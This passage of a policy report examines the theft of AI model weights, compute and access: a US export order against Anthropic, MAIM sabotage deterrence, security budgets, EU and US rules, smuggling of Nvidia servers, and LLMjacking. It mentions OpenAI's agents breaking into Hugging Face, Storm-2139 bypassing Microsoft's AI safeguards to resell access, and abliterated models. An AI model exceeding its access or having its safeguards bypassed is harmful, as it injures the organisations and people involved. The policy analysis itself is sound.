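In between, on 12 June 2026, the department used export law to order Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic couldn't separate out foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A way round Fable's safeguards, rather than a theft, apparently prompted the order. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends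 Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to treat a model as a controlled item and remote use as an export. One of Anthropic's customers challenged the order in court.

Fable became available again on 1 July, but foreigners who had stolen nothing had lost access along with everyone else. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that a country able to cut off access overnight would harm its own AI companies as well as its customers, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Washington will find it harder to offer access as a reward for restraint if it can withdraw that access by letter.

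### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most drastic proposal concerns threats between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, before it finished. They would do so because a state that built superintelligence might dominate every other state if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Since such projects are easy to sabotage, a state that understood this would not race for dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age.

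Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings. It then moves to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often. The later steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, physical attacks on them, and finally threats to things unrelated to AI. Most of these steps are denial by offensive means, because the rival loses the project it was pursuing, and only the last is punishment in Snyder's sense.

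MAIM fits poorly with punishing the theft of weights, because its escalation ladder lists stealing weights as a form of covert sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues do want developers to protect weights against terrorists and against employees who would release them on principle. But they call security against a superpower implausible. Achieving it could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, including the many Chinese nationals at American AI companies. They also worry more about a public release than about a rival superpower getting a copy, because a public release would let terrorists use the model too.

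This conflicts with the protection view. The isolated networks and shielded buildings of the SL5 standard would stop rivals from stealing weights, but they would also stop rivals from seeing what a laboratory is doing or quietly disrupting it. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this second effect as a danger. The superpowers followed similar reasoning in the 1970s, when they limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

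Critics doubt that a government would know when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line and that MAIM has no obvious equivalent. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to frontier development, notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that enforcing a red line assumes a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the standoff is stable only if each side can both see enough of the other's work and sabotage it.

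Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies takes only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or an office messaging program, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. In future, an AI system might inspect a site and report only whether it was breaking the rules. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a response to critics, also restates the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. That is a good reason to expect threats, but it doesn't help a government identify which training run is dangerous. Two governments that draw the line in different places could each think the other had attacked without cause.

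Escalation is the more frightening problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks probably unnecessary. They want states to prepare better cyberattacks, agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means and build data centres far from cities. These precautions would limit the damage, but they rely on rivals cooperating when they distrust each other most. The precedents in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* include cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. In the first two, a much stronger country attacked a weaker one, and the third took place during a war, so these cases provide little evidence of how the United States or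 China would react to sabotage by the other.

A state might also hide its project or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction. This argument is convincing for one giant site, but less so if developers learn to train models across many smaller ones. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves see inspections as useful for a distant future in which AI needs less computing power or less centralisation. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that deterrence would probably slow AI down without stopping it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this too, since they don't want the standoff to last for decades.

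### Threats after the copy is gone

A state that seizes territory can give it back, so its victim can keep up the pressure until it does. The economist Thomas Schelling called this compellence, as distinct from deterrence. It hardly works for stolen weights, because a thief can hand over a file, promise to delete every other copy and secretly keep one, and no inspector could prove that every copy was gone.

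Once a country discovers that a model has been stolen, punishing the thief will reduce the country's trade or risk retaliation, and it won't restore exclusive possession of the model. A thief who foresees this may not believe the threat of punishment. Legislators can make the threat more believable by setting the penalty in advance. Congress tried to do this by making sanctions mandatory, but the president can waive them, so a thief may still doubt that they will be imposed. A government also has a reason to punish the theft if it expects its companies to build better models later, since the thief may want to steal those too.

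The other option is to penalise use, because stolen weights are of little value to a thief until they are run. Sanctions on companies that benefit from a theft do this, as do American orders that block imports made with stolen trade secrets. In 2011 a federal appeals court allowed such an order against railway wheels from China. In 2015, however, the same court held that these orders cover only physical goods, not data that arrives electronically. They would therefore probably not cover an AI service that runs on stolen weights abroad and serves American customers online.

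Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that developers could announce that they have hidden flaws in their models' weights that would expose anyone who stole and used the models. The announcement might be a bluff. Like the faulty goods the CIA supplied to Moscow, this would reduce a model's value to the thief without the developer having to identify the thief. But if someone else discovered such a flaw, it could also harm the developer's customers.

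Penalties on use work best against companies, whose products are public. An intelligence service that runs a stolen model to break codes sells nothing and may never reveal that it has the model. The victim can still threaten to punish the service if it passes the model to an ally or publishes it. For that threat to work, the victim has to hold back some of its worst penalties when it punishes the theft, or the thief will have nothing left to lose by sharing the model.

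## The view that full protection costs too much

Threats of punishment may not stop a state, but that doesn't mean a developer should build the strongest possible defences. Some sceptics doubt that any measures could protect a file in daily use from a state that made stealing it a top priority. Others think such protection may be possible but would do the developer and the public more harm than good. Most sceptics would still want enough security to keep out criminals and make theft difficult for spies, and would accept the remaining risk.

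### Slower research and a lost lead

AI researchers try many small changes, most of which fail. Each trial takes longer if a researcher needs approval for code before it can access the weights, or permission to see a colleague's results. Even people who want much better security accept this. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied the practices of OpenAI and Anthropic, considers them far too weak. She suggests isolated systems, stricter control of suppliers and fewer employees with access, Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. World Journal's *Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports that she expects such changes to slow the companies down, make them less competitive and have a real economic cost.

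Nobody has published a good estimate of the delay. OpenAI has worked under milder restrictions since 2025. In *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, Wilkins describes a policy of "information tenting", which limits who may know about a sensitive project, and computers that block outside connections unless someone approves them. OpenAI kept releasing new models at a fast pace, so restrictions like these seem bearable, but working in a laboratory with no internet connection at all could be very different.

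A company that slows down alone also helps its rivals. Suppose it is six months ahead, and its security rules cut its speed to 80 per cent of its nearest rival's. It then loses a fifth of a month of its lead every month, so the lead is gone after 30 months.

Advocates of protection reply that a theft could wipe out the lead in a day. With the same numbers, the rules shorten the lead by 0.2 months each month, and a theft removes all six months. So at the start the rules are worth having if they remove a risk of theft above 0.2 ÷ 6, or 3.3 per cent a month, which is about a third over a year. A developer who thinks the risk is lower, and who cares only about its lead, has a reason to choose lighter security. But this comparison leaves out the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else. If all developers had to follow the same rules, none would fall behind the others by complying, though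 they could still fall behind foreign companies outside the rules.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Strict security also affects who knows what a powerful model can do. If a laboratory limits what each employee knows and keeps its best model on an isolated network, a handful of people may decide what to use the model for, and employees who might have objected may never hear about it. If a government provides the guards and the clearances, it gains influence over the laboratory.

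Outside inspectors already have trouble getting access to AI models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May 2026 that European regulators depended on AI companies to volunteer access. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to selected partners, and the British AI Security Institute was the only authority that had tested it directly. Such access can also create a security risk, because thieves can target the inspectors. When a journalist asked how the European Commission would prevent this, its spokesman offered no specifics.

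Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, takes the objection seriously, since he has written extensively about the harm of excessive government secrecy. He still wants the United States to treat its leading AI laboratories as strategic national assets, because transparency alone does not prevent espionage.

Supporters of protection can also answer that guarding a model's weights doesn't require hiding what the model can do. An evaluator can question a model without access to its weights, and the developer can publish the results. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, supports giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Such access would help with scrutiny, but it doesn't settle who should control a model that the public never gets to use.

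### Open weights

Advocates of open weights think giving everyone access to capable models does more good than harm. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a letter of July 2026 in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies argued that open weights let more people find and fix flaws, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. In a recent example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators used open-weight models because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified their work as an attack and blocked it.

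The risks of open weights are just as concrete. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a label for models altered to stop refusing requests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely.

Even if the letter is right, it doesn't follow that developers should guard closed weights less carefully. Google signed it and still keeps the weights of its best models private. A spy who copies a model gives one government access to it and does nothing for the defenders the letter is meant to help. The spread of open models does reduce the number of closed ones that need strong protection, because a thief has little reason to steal a model that is no better than a free one.

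### How much a company should spend

The best-known attempt to work out a sensible security budget comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model, an attack occurs with probability *t*, succeeds with probability *v* unless the company improves its security, and costs the company *λ* if it succeeds. The expected loss without further spending is therefore

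E = t × v × λ

Extra spending on security, *z*, lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but each additional dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company should stop when the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

In one of the two families of cases that Gordon and Loeb study, each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If *k* measures how effective the spending is, the company's total expected cost is

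z + E·e^(−kz)

where *e* is a mathematical constant of about 2.718. This cost is lowest when z = ln(kE) ÷ k. As a share of the expected loss, the best budget is

z ÷ E = ln(kE) ÷ (kE)

which is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent. It reaches that maximum when kE equals *e*. If security works badly, the company should buy little of it, and if it works extremely well, the company soon has enough. Gordon and Loeb get the same upper limit for their other family of cases, and the best budget is often much smaller. In one set of examples, it never exceeds 25 per cent.

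If a developer has a 10 per cent chance of losing $10 billion to a theft, its expected loss is $1 billion, and it should spend at most about $370 million on security. If the same theft would cost society as a whole $100 billion, the expected loss is $10 billion and the limit rises to about $3.7 billion.

These are upper limits, and the best budget depends on how well security works. If it is just effective enough to bring the company to its own limit, the public would want a budget of about $1.2 billion:

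| | Counting only the company's loss | Counting society's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss at a 10% chance | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Upper limit on spending | $370 million | $3.7 billion |
| Best budget with equally effective security | $370 million | $1.2 billion |
| Remaining chance of theft | 3.7% | 0.37% |

The company would stop at less than a third of what the public wants, and leave the risk ten times as high.

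Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses, and several of its assumptions don't fit model weights. They assume a risk-neutral company, which is unrealistic if a single loss could ruin it. They also assume that the company can buy security in small amounts, but a half-shielded building gives little protection. If the only effective option were a $900 million programme that cut the risk from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it would prevent $990 million of expected loss, and the company should pay for it even though it costs 90 per cent of the original expected loss.

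The model also covers a single period. If the remaining 3.7 per cent chance of theft recurred every year, the chance of at least one theft in ten years would be 31 per cent. The model assumes that defences do not affect the chance of an attack, whereas real thieves look for the weakest target.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that mathematicians have since extended the 37 per cent limit to many other cases. But a later analysis relaxed one of the original conditions and found cases in which a company should spend up to 100 per cent of the expected loss. The limit is therefore a poor guide to how much a frontier developer should spend, especially since nobody knows the true chance of a theft. Even without the limit, a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little.

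### Closing the gap

The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concluded that companies may invest less in cybersecurity than society needs, even when they act rationally, because their decisions impose costs on others, which economists call externalities. Opponents of regulation argue that AI companies already have strong reasons to be careful, since they don't want a disaster or Chinese dominance either. But a company that bears a tenth of the loss, as in the example, has only a tenth of the incentive to prevent it, and it may still be able to sell access to the model after a theft.

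Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, as saying that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A common standard would also help a company that fears slowing down while its rivals do not. But companies might do only what the standard lists. RAND (2024) said that nobody should treat its security levels as requirements or as part of a compliance regime.

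Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, and Anthropic says that protecting the most powerful models requires co-operation between government and industry. Taxpayers would then bear part of the cost of protecting a private company's main asset, which is reasonable if much of the benefit goes to the public.

Liability would close the gap most directly, because a developer that had to pay for the harm to others would include it in its calculations. The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed strict liability for harm from advanced AI, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. He has also proposed punitive damages in cases that came close to catastrophe. But if the weights were stolen, victims would first have to trace the harm to the stolen copy, and even then a company worth $50 billion couldn't pay for $100 billion of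 damage.

Audits would let regulators, insurers and investors see what a developer actually does. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that outsiders have little basis for judging current practices without more specific, binding commitments or independent oversight. An audit report that lists a developer's weak points would itself be worth stealing, so auditors need good security too.

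The sceptics' objections are much weaker against the cheaper measures. In May 2024 RAND judged that developers could centralise their weights, give fewer people access to them and hire outside testers within a year. None of these measures was widely used at the time.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to secure their models.

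Companies that sign the Code decide which attackers their security should stop and choose measures to match. The measures include protecting unreleased weights, making them harder to reach through other software, and guarding against insiders, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds that signatories will often need security that at least matches the state of the art. The Code doesn't prescribe any of RAND's levels, so companies and regulators can still disagree about how much protection is enough. The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, and the duty ends if the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

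The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand information, examine models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is enough to change its security budget if it expects the Commission to use its powers.

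The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that she wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received requests, but Euractiv's account suggests that many of these concerned only copyright. A company that ignores repeated requests risks a fine. In October, the news site Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

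American state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but the law doesn't specify how strong the protection must be. Stelling and colleagues note that fines can reach $1 million per violation and that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A fine of that size hardly matters to a developer with a budget of hundreds of millions. The law's duty to report serious incidents covers the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, so it would not require a developer to report a spy who copied the weights without causing either.

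New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has its own measure on frontier developers, SB 315.

### What companies promise

These laws rely heavily on companies' own frameworks, so the content of those frameworks matters. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scores cover all kinds of AI risk and measure written commitments, so a company may protect its weights better or worse than its score suggests. Some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

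Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues fear could let standards fall across the industry. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, for example, said that the company's adoption of its measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, which reflects the problem of a company slowing down alone.

Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to its models' abilities. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and argued that a company could not meet the strictest security requirements alone. In August, according to Mehta, it acknowledged in a risk report that its security was not good enough to stop sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers who use advanced techniques. Advocates of protection can cite that admission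 as a reason for binding rules. But Anthropic has in practice accepted much of the sceptics' position, since it continues to build better models after telling the public that a state might be able to steal the ones it has.

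## Do prices explain the theft of compute?

The economic view is easiest to test on computing power, because stolen servers and stolen access to AI models both have resale prices. The evidence mostly supports it, but government policy largely determines server prices in China, and some thieves keep the compute for themselves.

### Fewer thefts of more valuable loads

The data company Verisk publishes the best figures on stolen hardware, which come from CargoNet, its database of cargo thefts in the United States and Canada. According to *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026), there were 677 recorded incidents in the second quarter of 2026, 26 per cent fewer than a year earlier. But estimated losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million, so the average loss per incident roughly tripled.

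Thefts fell again in the third quarter, to 547 by Verisk's count, a third fewer than a year before. Such counts are provisional. Verisk's *Cargo theft holds steady in Q3* (2025) gave 772 incidents for the third quarter of 2025, but a one-third fall to 547 implies more than 800.

Thieves had begun to take more valuable loads before 2026. The number of incidents hardly changed in 2025, but the average value per theft rose by 36 per cent to $273,990, according to Verisk's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026). Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, metal thefts rose from 54 to 80, while thefts of car parts, drinks and groceries fell. Metal thefts had already nearly doubled in the year to mid-2025, when copper was trading near record prices, Claims Journal (2025) reported. This is consistent with the pattern in London, where copper thefts responded more strongly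 to prices than thefts of ordinary goods did.

Verisk names high-end computers and networking equipment as another main target, but it doesn't count AI servers separately. The price of Nvidia's B300 server in China doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. If thieves responded to price as they did in London, thefts of such servers should have risen by between 27 per cent, using the elasticity for ordinary goods, and 250 per cent, using the elasticity for copper. The public figures aren't detailed enough to check either estimate.

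The rise in losses is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a few multimillion-dollar thefts account for much of it, and because higher hardware prices increase the losses from loads that thieves would have stolen anyway. Verisk sells services to combat cargo theft, so it has a reason to emphasize the rising losses over the falling number of thefts.

### How the loads disappear

NBC found that thieves had taken more than $100 million of computing equipment and related goods in transit since June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. One theft in Reno, Nevada, earlier in the year or that summer, cost the owner $38 million. Two other loads, worth $13 million and $10 million, disappeared after a car hit the vehicle escorting the lorry. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* adds that off-duty police officers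 were among the escorts in the first case.

Daring Fireball's *Organized Thieves Are Targeting AI Server Chips With Violent Highway Hijackings* (2026) quotes a WIRED investigation describing two very similar attacks. These may well be the same attacks, since both news organisations relied on Gerardo Pachuca, a former detective who investigates cargo theft. WIRED couldn't confirm the attacks with five law enforcement agencies, but two freight-security specialists corroborated them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*.

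On 29 August, thieves in Oakland, California, collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware in a lorry passed off as a food company's, apparently without violence. The hardware was worth $11.4 million and bound for Texas. Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California* reports that investigators lost track of the lorry in San Bernardino County. Oakland police heard of the theft only on 13 September, which gave the thieves 15 days to move the goods. The police have announced no arrests.

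Fraud plays a part in most of these thefts, including some of the violent ones. Thieves break into freight companies' accounts to locate valuable loads, or they pose as a genuine haulier. Some buy a haulage firm with a good reputation and use its name. The driver who collects the goods may be an accomplice or may believe the job is real. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the FBI warned companies about such impersonation in April 2026. Hauliers have started to check drivers' papers more carefully, but shipments worth several million dollars still often travel as ordinary freight.

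Stolen AI servers should be hard to sell. They are specialised machines with serial numbers, usually bought by institutions and large companies, so Tom's Hardware doubted in *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists* that thieves could easily find a buyer. In Brazil, a photograph of a serial number in an online advertisement linked a graphics card to a theft at São Paulo's airport.

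Thieves can avoid that problem by finding a buyer abroad before they steal, and NBC reported that they do. Law enforcement officials believe that some of the equipment reaches countries under US export controls, including China. Freight investigators told WIRED that location signals from stolen components suggest many shipments go overseas. But nobody has publicly established where any stolen load ended up.

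### Why a stolen server can cost more than a new one

Buyers of stolen goods normally pay far less than the market price. Export controls can reverse this, because they bar Nvidia from selling its most powerful servers to Chinese customers. In mid-2026 a DGX B300, a server with eight restricted chips, sold for more than $1.1 million in China, compared with about $550,000 in the United States.

Buyers in China also run less risk than people who buy from a fence. China doesn't ban trade in these chips as long as somebody has paid the import taxes, and dealers advertise them on social media, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. A buyer used to smuggled servers has little reason to ask whether a server was also stolen.

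By November the price had risen much further. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found asking prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), which draws on South China Morning Post interviews with three resellers, gives a similar Chinese price but puts it at only 2.5 to 4 times the US price, because it uses a higher US price. The resellers have a reason to make their stock sound scarce, but several news organisations found the same steep rise.

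The table applies Becker's break-even calculation to the theft of one server, with a penalty equivalent to losing $3 million. In the last column, a thief who is caught also loses the proceeds.

| What the thief receives | Gain | Theft pays while the chance of punishment is below | The same, if capture also costs the thief the proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the US price | $165,000 | 5.5% | 5.2% |
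| 30% of the mid-2026 Chinese price | $330,000 | 11% | 9.9% |
| The full mid-2026 Chinese price | $1.1 million | 37% | 27% |
| The full Chinese price at $3 million | $3 million | 100% | 50% |

A break-even point of 100 per cent would mean that theft pays unless capture is certain. That is hard to believe, because police who catch the thief will often recover the server or the money. The difference between the two columns hardly matters at ordinary fence prices, but at $3 million the break-even point in one column is half that in the other.

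Few thieves can expect the full Chinese price, because drivers, warehouse owners and smugglers all want a share. A smuggler can also order the same server from a dealer through a front company for about $550,000, so he will pay a thief more than that only if dealers have become hard to fool. A thief in California who sells to a smuggler therefore probably gets less than $550,000 per server, which puts the break-even point at 18 per cent or lower. Most of the extra money paid in China goes to whoever gets the server into the country.

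A measure against smuggling could therefore make theft worse. If dealers check their customers more carefully, smugglers will find it harder to buy servers and may offer more for stolen ones.

### Smuggling without theft

Most restricted servers in China seem to have been bought rather than stolen. A company buys the servers where the sale is legal and names itself, or a data centre in a permitted country, as the final user. Intermediaries then send them on to China. Several dealers may handle the same server, and each can claim that it didn't know the real destination.

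Estimates of the scale of chip smuggling are rough. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times used contracts, company filings and interviews to trace at least $1 billion of restricted chips that reached China in about three months of 2025. At the price it reported, $420,000 to $490,000 for a rack of eight chips, $1 billion would buy 16,000 to 19,000 chips.

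Theft looks small next to smuggling. NBC's $100 million figure for thefts covers several months and includes cables, memory and other equipment. Even if every stolen load had gone to China, theft would have supplied goods at no more than about a tenth of the rate that the Financial Times found for smuggling.

Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that restricted chips were found in the network of a Chinese state company, and that Nvidia dismisses smuggling as "a drop in the bucket". Smuggled chips may be a small part of Nvidia's sales, but they can still matter a great deal to a Chinese developer that has no other way to get such chips.

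US prosecutors have brought increasingly large cases:

- In November 2025 they charged four people with smuggling hundreds of Nvidia chips to China, the case that Gerut (2025) describes in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*. The defendants had allegedly used a Florida company that claimed to deal in property.
- In December 2025 prosecutors in Texas announced that a businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. People in the scheme had relabelled chips with the name of a fake company.
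- In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two others. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, many of which went on to China, and that the defendants had used dummy servers to fool inspectors.

The prosecutions seem to have raised prices. Reuters attributed a sharp price rise in spring 2026 to pressure on the grey market and strong demand from Chinese technology companies (*Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, carried by The Standard). Semafor also linked the doubling of some server prices to the crackdown (*Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*).

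Higher prices offset some of the extra risk. In 2025 a smuggler who bought a rack for about $300,000 could sell it for $450,000, a profit of $150,000. A smuggler who buys a server for $550,000 and sells it for $3 million makes $2.45 million before expenses. If a smuggler who gets caught loses the purchase price and another $3 million, the chance of punishment at which smuggling stops being profitable rises from about 4 to 41 per cent. Prosecutors would have to catch smugglers far more often to keep the trade as unattractive as before.

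If the crackdown is meant to keep chips out of China, a price rise caused by short supply suggests that it is working. But it also means that anyone who can still get a server across the border earns more for it, which gives thieves more reason to steal servers from their owners in California.

### Can a chip have an immobiliser?

Nvidia already refuses to service servers that reach China illegally, but buyers evidently find other people to maintain them, and the machines keep working.

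A location check would show whether a chip had left its permitted country. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 100 × response time in milliseconds

A chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the response, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip signs its response with a secret key so that another machine can't reply in its place. But if the smuggler disconnects the chip from the internet, the manufacturer learns only that it has stopped responding.

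Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory for exported advanced chips and to require sellers to report signs of diversion. A smuggler won't install optional software, so a voluntary system mainly helps honest owners keep track of their machines.

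A location check by itself is more like LoJack, the hidden tracker that police used to recover stolen cars, than an immobiliser. American officials can't recover a server from Shenzhen, but they can investigate the company that ordered it and stop that company from buying more.

To work like an immobiliser, the chip would have to stop running unless the manufacturer regularly renewed its permission. This should work well against thieves who rob lorries, because the owner can report the missing serial numbers. Diverted chips are harder to stop, because nobody reports them missing and the manufacturer needs a reliable location check before it can refuse permission. The cost could be modest. If such a lock added $1,000 to the price of each $550,000 server, it would pay for itself by preventing the loss of one server in 550.

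The buyers are also more capable than car thieves. Car thieves needed about ten years to weaken the immobiliser's advantage, whereas a Chinese buyer may have skilled engineers, unlimited time with the chip and millions of dollars to gain. A lock might also have to last for years, because old chips can stay valuable. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips tripled in price and sold for up to $82,000.

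Lawful customers may object as well. After Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about possible back doors, the company said that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any, because hackers could exploit them. The objection is serious, since a mistake or a break-in at the manufacturer could shut down lawful customers' data centres.

### AI access at up to 97 per cent off

Sysdig, a cloud-security company, coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024. Its researchers had watched intruders use stolen cloud credentials to find out which AI models a victim's account could reach, apparently to sell the access. They estimated that such an intruder could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day.

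In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, and in February 2025 it named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company said the group had collected exposed customer keys, bypassed the safeguards on Microsoft's AI service and resold access. Some buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities. Those buyers were paying for a service Microsoft doesn't sell, so they wouldn't have switched to a cheaper lawful subscription.

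In January 2026 Pillar Security, another security company, described a campaign it named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Attackers searched the internet for poorly protected AI servers, checked which ones worked and offered access through an online marketplace. Pillar recorded about 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers. The division of labour resembles that between burglars and fences, since the person who finds a way in doesn't have to find the customer.

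Google's investigators later found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site summarising a Financial Times report. At that discount, a $200-a-month subscription would cost $6. The investigators had also seen a large rise in LLMjacking during 2026.

Part of the discount reflects the risk that the access will soon stop working. A $200 monthly subscription is worth about $6.70 a day, so a buyer who pays $6 gets a fair deal if the access lasts a day. But some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the account. If accounts lasted only a day, the seller would need about 30 of them to fill a one-month order and would receive 20 cents for each. The guarantee makes sense only if stolen accounts cost the seller almost nothing or usually last much longer.

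Competition from lawful sellers also limits the price thieves can charge. Most people can buy access directly from an AI company, so they won't pay a thief more than the official price for an account that might vanish. Servers sell at a premium in China because no one can lawfully sell the same machine to buyers there.

A ban alone doesn't create a premium, though. The price rises most when smugglers also can't easily expand the supply. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China either, but a seller can send a key there in a second and find more keys to meet extra demand. A server weighs well over 100 kilograms, and every additional one has to cross a border.

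### Making stolen access worthless

An account owner can limit what a stolen key is worth. The most a thief can spend is the spending cap or the rate of spending multiplied by how long the key keeps working, whichever is lower.

A thief who uses $100,000 of AI services a day uses about $4,200 an hour, so an owner who cancels the key after an hour loses about that much. A $500 spending cap stops the thief after about seven minutes, even if nobody has noticed the theft.

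Cancelling a key depends on someone spotting the problem, so a stolen key can stay usable for a long time. The xAI key on GitHub still worked after almost two months. A spending cap works without anyone watching, but if it is too low, a busy day can shut down the customer's own product. Companies therefore have a reason to set caps well above normal use, which lets a thief run up large charges before reaching the cap.

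Short-lived credentials expire after, for example, an hour, and the customer's software automatically requests new ones. If an employee accidentally publishes a credential, it will probably have expired by the time a criminal tries it. An intruder who controls the software can still get new credentials, so the customer also has to protect that software.

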